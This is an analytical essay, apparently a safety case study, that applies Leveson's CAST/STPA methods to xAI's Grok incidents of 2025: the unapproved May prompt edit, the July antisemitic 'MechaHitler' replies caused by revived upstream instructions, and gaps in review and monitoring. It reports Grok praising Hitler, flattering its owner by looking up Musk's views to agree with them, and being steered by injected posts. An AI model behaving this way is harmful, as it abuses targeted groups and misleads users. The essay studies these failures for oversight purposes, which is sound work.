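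The Hollywood exchange is harder to classify. Nobody in it named Jews before Grok did, but "once you know" was already an insinuation, and the question about "a particular group" was leading. A model that infers what a user is hinting at might well give the same answer without any instruction about tone. Musk's remark that Grok was too compliant fits this exchange, and fits the one under Torba's post even better. Such baiting had happened before. According to NPR, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler in 2016, less than 24 hours after its release. But in the part of the Steinberg exchange that reporters published, nobody baited Grok into its remark about her surname.

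If Grok did start some of this content itself, the instruction to match a thread's tone explains less than xAI suggested, and the permission to offend explains more. Both changes contained a version of that permission, so this doesn't settle which one was responsible.

### Which change mattered more

Grok may have had both instructions at once for part of 8 July. Both encouraged it to make provocative claims, but the weekend line allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated. The revived line, about not being afraid to offend, had no such condition. If xAI's time for the upstream update is correct, the periods were roughly as follows.

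| Period (Pacific time) | "Politically incorrect" line | Old upstream instructions | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 5 July to 4 PM on Sunday 6 July | Not yet published | Absent | First reply about Hollywood |
| 4 PM on Sunday to 11 PM on Monday 7 July | Published | Absent | Possibly the replies about "Jewish executives" (dated 6 July, hour unknown) |
| 11 PM on Monday to about 3 PM on Tuesday 8 July | Published until xAI removed it on Tuesday | Active for the 16 hours xAI reported | Praise of Hitler, "MechaHitler" |

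The published prompt contained the new line for about 31 hours before the upstream update, and the worst known replies from before the update are the ones about Hollywood. After the update, Grok praised Hitler. That sequence favours xAI's view that the old instructions caused most of the harm on Tuesday. Users may also have contributed to the increase, because far-right accounts began deliberately provoking the bot once they saw what it would write.

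Later events point the same way. The Decoder reports that on 15 July xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, after saying it had deleted the old instructions. If the public line had been enough on its own to produce the replies of 8 July, similar replies should have followed, but The Decoder's history of the prompt changes includes no second episode. This is weak evidence, though, because xAI had also replaced the underlying model and rewritten other parts of the prompt.

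Early press reports blamed the weekend edit, since it was the only change visible outside xAI. Alex Mahadevan, who works on artificial intelligence at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that if you "turn the dial for politically incorrect", you get a flood of such posts. Grok gave a similar explanation in a post quoted by eWEEK, which said that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters". Grok's posts were no more reliable as evidence of its instructions than they had been in May, and it might have been repeating what users were saying. xAI removed the line on Tuesday, which suggests that someone there suspected it too, but the company did not mention the weekend edit in its later explanation.

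Both changes probably contributed to the replies on 8 July, and the upstream update probably contributed more. A smaller problem had already appeared over the weekend, and xAI has not explained it. xAI could test how much each change contributed by running Grok 3 on the same posts with each set of instructions separately, with both, and with neither. It said it had simulated the threads that triggered the bad replies to confirm its fix, so it had the material for this test.

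### The Grok 4 faults of 15 July

On 15 July, xAI acknowledged two new problems with Grok 4. The model tended to give its surname as "MechaHitler", a meme produced by the 8 July posts, so one model's output had become source material for the next. Also, when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but that it was xAI's product, and then searched for what Musk or the company had said so that it could agree with them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that it did this especially on controversial subjects.

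Neither fault required a mistaken edit or any old code. A model that searches for itself will find whatever people have posted about it, and by then people had posted a great deal about Grok and Hitler. xAI dealt with both faults by adding instructions to the system prompts, which Willison (2025) quotes. It told Grok to reason for itself and not to rely on what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok have said. It also told the model that for questions about its own identity or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and it should avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that second instruction, presumably because users could still persuade the model to search.

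xAI was also using the instruction about politically incorrect claims again a week after removing it. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found it in Grok 4's prompt after the changes of 15 July, with the same requirement that the claims be well substantiated. MediaPost may have looked at a different file from the one The Decoder describes, since the repository holds separate prompts for the chat assistant and the reply bot, but on either account the line was back in use.

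## How a prompt edit works as a control action

xAI used prompt edits to repair Grok in July, and on its own account an edit to the bot's prompt had caused the May replies. Whether an edit is safe depends on what it does to the bot's behaviour, so a CAST analysis begins by stating which behaviour was unacceptable. xAI has published no hazard analysis of Grok, which leaves an outsider to work backwards from what went wrong.

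### Losses, hazards and constraints

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) adapts Leveson's terms to products built on machine learning. Losses include harm to society or to how people see a group. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under certain conditions, and reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint.

The loss in May was that people who had asked about baseball or television received claims about a "white genocide", and xAI presumably lost some of their trust. The hazard was that the public bot was running on an effective prompt that made it raise a political claim regardless of the question. The constraint is that the bot must never run on such a prompt.

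In July, the loss was Grok's antisemitic abuse and praise of Hitler in public threads. The hazard was that Grok was running on a prompt that could lead it to write hateful replies during ordinary use of X. The constraint is that the public bot must not run on such a prompt, however hostile the thread.

Authorization is one way of enforcing the constraint, so it belongs in the control structure rather than in the definition of the hazard. If the hazard in May were defined as an unauthorized edit, an employee who corrected a typo without approval would have created a hazard, and a harmful edit that everyone approved would not count. The "politically incorrect" line of July had approval, as far as outsiders know.

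Separating the hazard from the loss also clarifies the timing. In May, almost any question could turn the hazard into a loss. In July, if xAI's account is right, the hazard began at 11 PM on Monday, but the worst known replies came on Tuesday, in response to certain kinds of questions. For part of that night, Grok may have been in a hazardous state that nobody could have detected from its replies.

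### Who could act on Grok, and what they could learn

Musk is the highest controller in the public record. A full diagram would have regulators above him, but nothing public shows that a regulator gave xAI any order about Grok's prompts before either incident. WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok called "misinformation and disinformation" the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to "low fertility rates", one of his concerns.

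Musk's control action is to demand a change, and his feedback includes replies he sees on X. Both are documented, but there is no record of how his demands reach an engineer, and no evidence connects him to the May edit or the upstream update. Someone who corrects Grok based on individual replies can see whether the offending answer has changed, but not what else changed with it. In Leveson's example, the head of an oil company needs a coarse picture of all the refineries. For Grok, that might be a daily count of off-topic or abusive replies, and it isn't known whether anyone at the top of xAI received one.

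The engineering managers, who in 2025 included Babuschkin, come next. xAI has confirmed that it had a policy on prompt changes and a code review process. We infer from how companies usually work that managers also decide who has access and discipline people who break the rules. Managers should get feedback from reviewers and monitoring, but in February, X users found the unapproved line in the live prompt.

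Engineers can edit the prompt, update the code around it or retrain the model. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI used two of these methods on the same fault in July, patching Grok 4's prompt while it worked on a fix to the underlying model. Prompt edits can follow each other within days. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, reproduces updates to the "Ask Grok" prompt from 12 and 15 July. xAI never said outright who made the May edit, but an AP report in Newsday (2025) attributes it to an employee. That person presumably received feedback through a message from the release tool and perhaps through alerts from the automated systems that xAI mentioned in May, but what those systems showed is unknown.

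An engineer's change reaches the model through the serving software, which includes the upstream code path. In control terms, this software is an actuator, the part that carries out a controller's command. Leveson notes in her 2026 article that software can now act as an actuator. The most useful feedback would be a copy of the exact text the software sent to the model, but xAI has not said whether it keeps one.

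One reply from May shows why a copy would help. In a report collected by the AI Incident Database, a user asked about a way to clear the sinuses, and Grok answered that the question seemed unrelated to "the provided analysis on white genocide". The word "provided" suggests that the model had received text about South Africa alongside the user's post, as Fraser suspected. But the phrase is Grok's own wording and could refer to its system prompt instead.

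At the bottom of the structure, the model writes a reply and the Grok account publishes it. Some control existed between these two steps by 8 July at the latest, when xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the same announcement, in which xAI credits "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly. User complaints are the best-documented feedback in the structure, but they arrive only after the public has seen the reply.

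### Grok as a controlled process and as a controller

The simplest way to model a prompt edit is as a command from an engineer to a system. Hong and colleagues do this for an imaginary chatbot service that recommends hiking trails. In their diagram, one control action is data scientists changing the language model's version or its prompts. Hong and colleagues check this action against a list of ways a command can go wrong, such as being absent, incorrect or badly timed. They find that data scientists might upgrade too early because they trust a new version without checking how it works with the rest of the service. They used GPT-4o to help generate the analysis, which started with 1,159 hazards and ended with 50 after merging. The example shows that prompt changes fit into the method, but not that the method would have prevented an accident.

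If Grok is the controlled process, the May edit is a command from somebody with access to the prompt. The analyst asks what that person wanted, what they expected the edit to do and how they would have found out if they were wrong. The edit was unsafe whether the person was a saboteur or careless, and the analyst doesn't need to settle which first, because Leveson's hazard-analysis method, STPA, doesn't distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes.

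This model makes Grok look too passive, like a valve that opens on command. The effect of a prompt edit depends on how the language model interprets it together with the rest of the input, including posts by strangers.

The alternative is to treat Grok itself as a controller. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models for safety analysis, and it lists the language model as a controller along with the on-call engineer and several automatic checks. For Grok, the controlled process would be the conversation on X, replies would be control actions, and the posts users write in response would be feedback. The control algorithm, which is the procedure a controller uses to choose its actions, would be the effective prompt as the trained model interprets it, so editing the prompt would change the algorithm.

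The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that in May users repeatedly told Grok its answers were off topic, including its answers to questions about cartoons and landscapes. The feedback was correct, and it reached one controller, Grok, within seconds. But Grok had no authority to change its own instructions, and the complaints may not have reached anyone with that authority.

In July, the old instructions changed how Grok used its feedback. According to xAI's statement in Engadget, they caused the bot to reinforce "any previously user-triggered leanings" in a thread, including hate speech. This is like a thermostat turning the heater on when the room is already hot. Grok may have tended to copy its users even without these instructions. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of Grok's conversations on X, includes one in which a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at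 the bot. Grok gave a factual explanation about heat and muscle proteins, in language about as foul as the user's. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post would strengthen such a tendency.

Treating Grok as a controller has drawbacks. The analysis can overlook the person who edited the prompt and treat the incident as only the bot's bad behaviour. *Who Controls the Conversation?* describes a similar mistake among users, who may attribute behaviour to the model's nature when it comes from a system prompt that somebody chose. The word "algorithm" also makes a language model sound much more predictable than it is, as if an engineer could work out the replies by reading the prompt, the way one could with the rule in a thermostat.

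*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) states that an AI system may be both a controlled process and a controller, which describes Grok better than either role alone. Grok is one level below the engineers and one level above the conversation. A prompt edit is therefore both a control action by an engineer and a change to Grok's control algorithm. The analyst has to ask why the engineer made the edit and how Grok behaved once it was running on the new text.

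### The unsafe control actions in May and July

Leveson distinguishes four types of inadequate control. A controller can give an unsafe command, fail to give one that safety requires, give a command at the wrong time, or stop a command too soon or apply it too long. The table applies these types to the two changes that xAI blamed for the incidents. "Documented" means only that xAI stated it, and nobody outside the company has been able to confirm its account.

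| Type | May: the prompt edit | July: the upstream update |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action given | Someone released an edit that directed a specific response on a political topic (documented). It also affected unrelated questions (inferred from the replies). | Someone released an update that put obsolete instructions back into the effective prompt (documented). |
| Needed action not given | The release system did not block an edit that lacked approval (inferred from xAI's remark that someone circumvented review). | Nobody had deleted the obsolete instructions from the code (inferred from the fact that an update could revive them). |
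| Wrong time | The edit went live at about 3:15 AM (documented), when few colleagues were probably watching (inferred). | xAI noticed bad replies in the morning but did not disable the bot until 3:13 PM (documented). |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The edit stayed in force for some hours (inferred from press reports; exact duration unknown). | The old instructions stayed in force for 16 hours (documented). |

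On 8 July, the bot kept running for more than three hours after xAI first saw a problem, even if "morning" meant shortly before noon. The company said it began investigating immediately. An engineer who expected to find the faulty line within minutes might reasonably have left the bot on, or nobody on duty may have had the authority to turn it off. A CAST investigator would ask the people involved why it stayed on, but the public record doesn't show the reason.

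The types overlap, since a late shutdown and an instruction that ran too long partly describe the same delay. The number of entries in a column therefore doesn't measure how badly xAI performed. Neither incident includes a clear case of an action that stopped too soon.

The "politically incorrect" line of 6 July isn't in the table because it was a separate control action. Like the May edit, it was an instruction that somebody wrote and meant Grok to follow. But nobody has claimed that it bypassed review, so if it contributed to the replies of 8 July, an approved command was unsafe.

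### Why July is the harder case

Whoever released the May instruction presumably meant Grok to receive it. According to xAI, nobody meant Grok to receive the July lines. Someone had written them for an earlier version of the bot, perhaps for good reasons. The engineer who released the July update was presumably trying to change something else, which xAI has not described.

Leveson's definition of an unsafe control action still covers this, because it includes the context. Releasing an update to the upstream code is routine work, but it is unsafe when the update will reactivate obsolete instructions. The analyst then has to find out what the engineer believed about the old code. Since xAI called the result unexpected, the engineer probably believed the code would do nothing, or didn't know it was there.

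Leveson also classifies flaws by where they occur in the control loop. A command can be wrong because the controller has bad information, a bad procedure or a false process model. A correct command can fail to take effect because something alters it on the way or the process doesn't carry it out. Several controllers can also interfere with one another.

The May edit was a wrong command, whereas the central flaw in July was in the channel that carries commands to the model. The upstream code added old lines to the engineers' current prompt before it reached the model. xAI wrote that those lines steered Grok to ignore its core values in certain circumstances. If the current prompt expressed those values, the engineers had given an appropriate command and Grok did not follow it.

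The old code probably added its instructions as designed, so an investigator would learn little by looking for a broken part.

Leveson takes the term *asynchronous evolution* from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. It describes cases in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in related parts. One of her examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4 but kept the older rocket's inertial reference software, which measures how the rocket is moving. The new trajectory violated an assumption in that software, which then sent an error message. The flight computer interpreted the message as data about the rocket's orientation and gave the engine nozzles an unsafe command. The rocket was lost shortly after launch.

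Something similar seems to have happened with Grok. xAI had replaced Grok's instructions, but the old ones were still in the code, and when they reached the model, it followed them as if they were current. The model may also have changed since xAI wrote them. If they dated from an earlier version of Grok, any testing was done on a model that might have responded more mildly to "not afraid to offend". This is speculation, because xAI hasn't said when it wrote them.

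Unlike Ariane's old software, which engineers had kept in use, xAI's old instructions were apparently inactive until the update revived them. Somebody therefore had to know what the inactive code would do if it ran, as well as check the new prompt against the code already running. The public repository lacked that code, so anyone who relied on the repository was wrong about the effective prompt on 8 July.

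People inside xAI may have had the same false picture. Leplat suggested that accidents are especially likely where two controllers act on the same process. He cited a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, although these were only a small percentage of all activity areas. That figure is decades old and comes from heavy industry, so it is only loosely relevant to a chatbot. But the effective prompt is a shared area in Leplat's sense, because the prompt file and the upstream code both add text to it. If separate teams maintained them, each team could have known its own part well without knowing what the model received. Two permissions to offend, one in the file and one in the code, could also easily reach Grok together without anybody having considered the combination.

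This analysis depends on xAI's account of the update. If someone deliberately switched the old instructions back on, the July incident was the same kind of case as the May one.

### How much a short edit changes the answers

Engineers can control Grok through its prompt only if they can predict roughly what an edit will do. The best public evidence on this is *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (Stuart Thompson and three colleagues, *New York Times*, 2 September 2025). It tested Grok's old prompts with 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

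According to the main result, quoted by the data visualisation blog FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, particularly those about the government or the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. At least 21 answers therefore moved right and about 14 moved left, so only a handful stayed the same. Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke", so he probably did not want the leftward changes.

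Some of the changes in Grok's answers also had little to do with the wording of the edits. The Decoder reports that on 8 July Grok called the number of genders "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said there were two. This change apparently came from the new instructions of 11 July, which, according to The Decoder, told Grok to act more independently and not to trust secondary sources blindly.

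The reporters also asked the same questions of a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that much of the public bot's slant came from the prompt and not from training. This evidence is weaker if the underlying model wasn't the same throughout, and The Decoder's account doesn't establish whether it was. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period the reporters examined.

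The test also has limited bearing on the two incidents. It measured political leaning on survey questions, which is a different behaviour from praising Hitler. It used system prompts sent through the API, without the posts and upstream code that complete the effective prompt on X. xAI never published the text of the May edit, so no outsider can confidently reproduce it.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) develops a method for detecting ideological bias in a model's outputs, and most of its experiments use short, artificial prompts. To test the method on a real prompt, the researchers took Grok 4's from xAI's repository and wrote a second version that favoured a conservative Christian worldview but kept the original's structure and tone. They concluded that the method also works on long commercial prompts. If so, an outsider could detect some slanted edits from the replies alone. However, the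 researchers tried only one altered version and wrote it to be biased, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary edit would change the replies.

The largest effects come from a more artificial experiment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models that researchers had deliberately trained in a way that gave them a Hitler persona. With no system prompt, the models said they were Hitler in 31% of cases. The one-line system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 69%, while "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" lowered it to zero.

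There is no evidence that xAI trained Grok on anything of the kind, so these percentages can't be applied to the July replies. They do show how much the effect of a harmless-looking line can depend on what a model has already learned. In the same experiment, the models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a separate set of questions 11% of the time without a system prompt and between 3% and 19% of the time with different ones, in no clear pattern. An engineer could not have predicted either result by reading the line about being funny.

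## Missing review: what CAST asks when approval is bypassed

xAI wrote in May that somebody had "circumvented" its code review process for prompt changes, and Neowin (2025) reported that the company did not disclose who. An investigation into blame would concentrate on finding that person. A CAST analyst also wants to know why the edit could reach the public without approval, because otherwise another employee could do the same thing a month later.

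### Rules people follow and rules the system enforces

Suppose a company tells its engineers to get a colleague's approval before they change the prompt. They will probably do so if they remember the rule, agree with it and have a colleague available. But an engineer who is in a hurry, or who thinks one more line is too trivial to bother anyone about, can skip the approval, and the bot will still run on the new text.

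An enforced review doesn't depend on the engineer's goodwill. Companies usually build one from two controls. First, the server that stores the prompt file rejects a change until someone other than its author has approved it. Second, only the release software can write to the live bot, and it releases only what the server has accepted. A company needs both, because engineers who can edit the prompt directly on the live system can bypass the approver.

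xAI said the review was "circumvented", which ordinarily means the change was released without it. By xAI's account, then, at least one route to the live bot worked without approval. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported that the edit "somehow skipped" the review, and people outside the company know little more than that. The review may have been only a written rule. xAI may have enforced it on the normal route but left another one open, such as a settings page that changes the live prompt directly. The person who made the edit may have been able to override the approval requirement, as administrators often can. Or someone may have tricked a reviewer into approving the edit, though "circumvented" would be an odd word for that.

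If there was a second route, the analyst would ask why it existed. There may have been a good reason, such as letting someone act alone when a bot starts writing abuse at three in the morning. But in most emergencies that person needs only to restore the last approved prompt or switch the bot off, and neither involves writing new text. A company can let whoever is on duty do both and still require a second person to approve every new instruction.

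### Leveson on planned and unplanned changes

Leveson argues that an organisation must evaluate how any planned change affects safety before making it, including changes to the organisation itself. One of her examples is the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England. Workers had replaced a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe without a proper hazard analysis. An earlier modification had caused the crack. Fixes to a prompt can build on each other in a similar way. In July, xAI edited Grok 4's prompt to deal with a meme that its own bot had created a week earlier.

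Leveson accepts that change controls take time and reduce flexibility, but thinks the number of accidents that follow intentional changes justifies them. Most industries already have such controls on paper. In her 2026 article, she complains that companies skip them and calls for "stronger internal controls" on planned changes. Her book adds that somebody should be responsible for compliance, and that managers should hold people to account for ignoring the procedure even when no accident results.

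By that standard, xAI had an opportunity in February, when the unapproved line about Musk and Trump did little harm. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a post, which Babuschkin later deleted, telling a critic that they were "over-indexing on an employee pushing a change" without asking anyone. His claim that the system was working rested on strangers finding the line after release. Leveson warns that people lower their estimate of a risk after a period of success, and she advises intervening before that happens. An xAI engineer who watched the February episode could reasonably have concluded that an unapproved edit was a minor matter, though nothing public shows whether anyone did.

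Unplanned changes are harder to control because nobody submits them for approval. Leveson's example is the 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. Controllers on a radar plane had stopped handing off helicopters as they entered and left the no-fly zone, and had stopped using the coded destination names that the helicopter pilots still used. Communication had become much worse, but nobody realised it until after the shooting.

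A review process can drift in the same way. Without anyone deciding it, approvals become quicker and less careful, people start using the emergency route for routine edits, or old instructions pile up in the code. Leveson's defence is to write down the assumptions that safety depends on and keep checking them. For xAI, one such assumption would be that every instruction in the live prompt has an approval on record. The company could check this by comparing its release log with its approvals every day. An edit that appeared only in the release log would show that someone had bypassed the review, even if the edit was harmless.

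### The Citichem case

Leveson's book teaches CAST through an accident at a chemical plant called Citichem Oakbridge. Before the accident, the plant restarted an idle production unit and moved a level gauge, which shows how full a tank is. Both changes should have triggered a review, even though neither looks much like a safety decision. Moving a gauge affects what the operators know about a tank, and an idle unit may no longer be in the condition people remember.

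Among other things, Leveson recommends that the plant in the example create a change procedure with a hazard analysis of every planned change. The plant manager or a designated safety representative should approve any change that affects safety equipment. If communication channels exist but people don't use them, she wants someone to find out why. She remarks that much of her list is ordinary good management, which the plant lacked entirely.

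Her advice about unused channels is the most useful for Grok. xAI already had a review process in May, so recommending one would add nothing. An investigator would ask how long approvals usually took, who could have given one at 3:15 in the morning, and how often engineers released small edits without one. If they did that every week, the May edit would look less like one person's misconduct and more like a normal practice that finally went badly.

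The Citichem case also shows that a review rule depends on people recognising what it covers. Someone who thinks moving a gauge is routine maintenance won't ask for a safety review. Similarly, a rule about prompt changes works only if engineers know which of their changes alter the prompt.

### When an engineer skips the review

The May edit best fits the case of bypassed approval, if xAI's account is right. Babuschkin said both that the employee who made the February edit asked nobody and that reviewers missed the change. If the first remark is accurate and the second is not, the February edit fits too.

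In a CAST analysis, investigators ask why skipping the review made sense to the person who did it. VentureBeat listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and an experiment gone wrong as possible explanations for the May incident, and xAI has not ruled out any of them. The reason affects what else the company should fix. Someone who was experimenting needed a private copy of the bot. Someone who found reviewers too slow needed faster ones, and will otherwise look for another way around review. Neither change would have satisfied someone making a political point, who could only have been stopped by a system that doesn't let one person release a prompt alone.

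### When someone powerful orders the edit

Approval means little if the reviewer can't refuse. Musk publicly demanded changes to Grok's answers, and PolitiFact reports that he had been promising to overhaul the bot for weeks before the July incident. Anyone who reviewed the "politically incorrect" line that weekend probably knew what the owner wanted. But there is no evidence that Musk ordered that line or the May edit. xAI said the May edit violated company policy. If so, the company probably didn't regard it as a legitimate order, but xAI was judging its own conduct and named nobody.

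An analyst would therefore ask who at xAI can overrule a reviewer, and whether overrides are recorded. Neither answer is public. Leveson's examples suggest why recording overrides matters. When the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost, NASA was regularly waiving more than 3,000 potentially critical failure modes so that the shuttle could fly, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years. The US Navy's submarine safety program granted only one exception to its requirements in more than 45 years. It did so in 1967 to meet pressing performance goals, and the submarine and its crew were lost less than a year later.

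Leveson doesn't show that the waiver caused the submarine's loss, and a single loss wouldn't prove it. The two cases still suggest that, for prompts, an owner who overrules a reviewer should have to sign the decision, and that the decision should expire unless somebody renews it.

### When a reviewer approves a harmful edit

The public edit of 6 July probably belongs here. xAI published it, never called it unauthorized, and soon restored its main instruction. That suggests the company accepted the wording, though xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed it beforehand.

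Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, quotes the sentence that followed the edit's instruction to assume media bias: "No need to repeat this to the user." A reviewer could have found the whole edit defensible, since requiring politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated sounds like a safeguard. To see the danger, the reviewer would have needed an accurate idea of how Grok would interpret the lines in a hostile thread, which careful reading alone doesn't provide.

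Willison also passes on an objection from Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a prompt edit, since such an edit can't push other models into Nazism. Even if the edit did trigger the behaviour, Bicking argued, xAI must have been much less strict than its competitors about the safety of the underlying model. He made this point before xAI blamed the old upstream instructions, but it applies to those as well. If he was right, a reviewer at another company could have approved the same line with little harm, but a reviewer at xAI needed to know how weakly this model would resist a bad instruction. An analyst would ask whether anyone at xAI knew that and, if so, whether they had told the reviewers.

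### When reviewers see only code

A reviewer of the July upstream update would have seen a change to a program. Code reviewers usually check whether a program runs correctly, is fast enough and breaks anything else. They could have judged all three correctly without realising that the update would add instructions to what Grok received.

The old instructions may not have been visible to a reviewer, who would normally see the lines that a change adds or removes and a little of the surrounding code. If the instructions were already in the code and the update only caused an old function to run again, the reviewer might have seen one altered line and none of the eleven instructions it brought back. This is a guess about the mechanism. xAI has not published the update, named the team that wrote it or said whether anyone reviewed it. Its July description of its standard procedures mentioned evaluations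 and tests but not code review.

An analyst would ask who, if anyone, was responsible for approving the effective prompt as a whole.

If nobody was, the gap is fairly simple to close. Prompt review should start whenever the text reaching the model changes, no matter which file an engineer edited. Software can assemble the complete input for a few sample posts before and after an update and show the reviewer the difference. In July, that comparison would have shown eleven unexpected instructions if the update affected the samples. The reviewer could have asked why a code update was adding instructions at all, without needing to predict how Grok would respond to them.

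Written reasons would also help. Leveson describes a requirement that TCAS, the system that warns pilots of possible collisions, protect aircraft closing on each other at up to 1,200 knots. The engineers recorded that they based this figure on the performance of aircraft at the time, so anyone planning for faster aircraft can see what to re-examine. If whoever wrote the line about not being afraid to offend had recorded which version of Grok it was for and why it was necessary, an engineer who came across it in the code would have had some warning.

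### What pre-approval could have prevented

In May xAI promised that employees would not be able to change the prompt without review. Under the strictest version of that promise, no change could reach the live bot by any route without a second person's approval. This safeguard would have helped much more in some of the four cases than in others.

| Case | Effect of an unavoidable second approver | Closest known change |
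|---|---|---|
| An engineer skips the review | Blocks the edit until a colleague approves it | The May edit; possibly February |
| Someone powerful orders the edit | Helps only if the approver can safely refuse | None established |
| A reviewer approves a harmful edit | None, unless the approver has better information | Probably the public July edit |
| Reviewers see only code | None, unless the approver sees the assembled prompt | Possibly the upstream July update |

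Pre-approval was therefore a sensible response to the incident xAI had just had, but it would have done much less about the next one. The promise covered only employees who "modify the prompt", and the engineer who released the upstream update may not have thought of it as modifying a prompt. xAI could have kept its promise and still had the July incident. It is unknown whether xAI did keep the promise, since it has released no evidence that the new checks existed by July.

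BetaNews understood the promise as extra steps in the existing review that would make it harder for staff to "sneak in changes". If someone had found a way around the review, extra steps would be the wrong remedy, because they would slow the approved route, leave the bypass open and tempt more people to use it. xAI needed to find and close the route that the May edit took, and it has not said that it did.

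xAI's later policy doesn't settle the matter. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company commits to a full assessment of its frontier models' systemic risks at least once a year, and adds that it "may" run smaller evaluations at appropriate trigger points. An annual assessment is far too slow to act as a review of prompt edits.

### What readers could see on GitHub

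xAI's other promise was to publish the prompts. In the statement quoted by IT-Online, it wrote that the public would be able to review them and "give feedback to every prompt change". This partly worked for the weekend edit in July, because anyone could read the new line on Sunday, well over a day before Grok praised Hitler. But xAI had not promised to wait for comments before releasing a change, or to act on them. In Leveson's terms, readers received feedback about the system but had no authority over it, so they could only complain, as they had in February.

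Publishing the prompts did not reveal the upstream update, because the repository lacked the code behind it. One of the revived instructions told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. It closely resembled a line in the prompt xAI published in May, but nobody reading that file could have known that the code would add the instruction back in July.

Even a careful reader of the repository could settle on a different cause from the one xAI later gave. On 10 July Willison's best guess, like that of the early press reports, was that the lines added over the weekend were "the root of the problem". Two days later he added a note about xAI's explanation.

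Willison called xAI's manual process for updating the repository inadequate and suggested updating it automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. This would guarantee that the published file matched the file in use and settle questions such as whether the weekend edit took effect on Sunday or Monday. It would not have revealed the July fault unless the automatic copy included text the upstream code added.

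Other parts of the effective prompt can't go into a repository. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, so it differed from person to person. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer showed that strangers could also supply instructions. After he posted about an invented phrase on X, Grok replied to a prompt containing that phrase with a haiku praising an AI product. xAI can't publish every user's details or predict every post, but it could publish the code that assembles the prompt, or a complete example with an invented user. The Decoder reports that someone asked xAI in May for more transparency about controls beyond the published prompts, and Babuschkin answered "Good point". In July, according to Engadget, xAI again promised to publish the new system prompt.

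Readers can independently check the published file only by asking the bot for its instructions and comparing the answer. Users found the February edit this way, and on 8 July the check might have revealed the old lines, though a model can also output a made-up prompt. The check may not always be available. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model that xAI released that week, reported that it would not show its system prompt, though Willison later added that the cause might be a display fault rather than a decision by xAI.

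On 15 July 2025 xAI published its repairs to Grok 4's prompts as separate, readable changes, the sort of record it had promised. By August 2026, however, the repository had gone about nine months without an update. The public copies have probably fallen behind the live prompts, since xAI seems unlikely to have stopped editing them when it had changed the reply bot's prompt twice in four days in July 2025.

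## Missing checks before users saw the output

Anyone who approves a prompt edit is predicting how Grok will respond to it. A company can also run the bot with the new prompt and read its output before release, during a staged rollout to a small share of users, or after everyone has the change.

In CAST, pre-release tests, staged rollouts and monitoring are feedback channels that update a controller's process model. Pre-release tests show the engineer how the bot answers questions the company chose. A staged rollout shows whoever runs the release how the bot answers real people, while it can harm only a few of them. Monitoring after full exposure shows the staff on duty what the bot is writing to everyone, but by then the public can read it too.

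Leveson writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel" (quoted in Goodreads' *Engineering a Safer World Quotes*). If a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too high, the room will stay five degrees too cold, however good the heater is. If xAI learns about bad replies only from complaints, it can't respond before the first complaint. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Leveson notes that before NASA's shuttle program lost *Columbia*, it was gathering six hundred metrics every month.

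### What xAI has said about its tests

In its July explanation, xAI said that it follows "standard procedures" to test performance and behaviour before releasing changes to the bot. It said that when it has a new version of the underlying model, staff test the model alone, then connect it to @grok and test the combination. This testing includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Staff also test the bot's system prompt and tools "against the distribution of personas on X", which presumably means simulated users of various kinds.

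xAI never said that these tests missed the July fault. Its general sentence about "changes" would cover the upstream update, but the detailed steps concern a new model, and the July update didn't involve one. xAI may have tested the update and seen nothing wrong, in which case it would need better tests. It is also possible that nobody ran the tests because the update looked like routine work on the code, and xAI would then need a rule about when to run them.

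A letter that xAI sent to members of Congress in August leaves unclear whether the update was tested before release. According to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, said the company conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update to Grok. But she also called the fault a bug that "deviated sharply from the rigorous processes we employ". Strictly speaking, only the people releasing an update can deviate from a process, so Lim may have been admitting that this one skipped the tests, or she may have chosen her words loosely.

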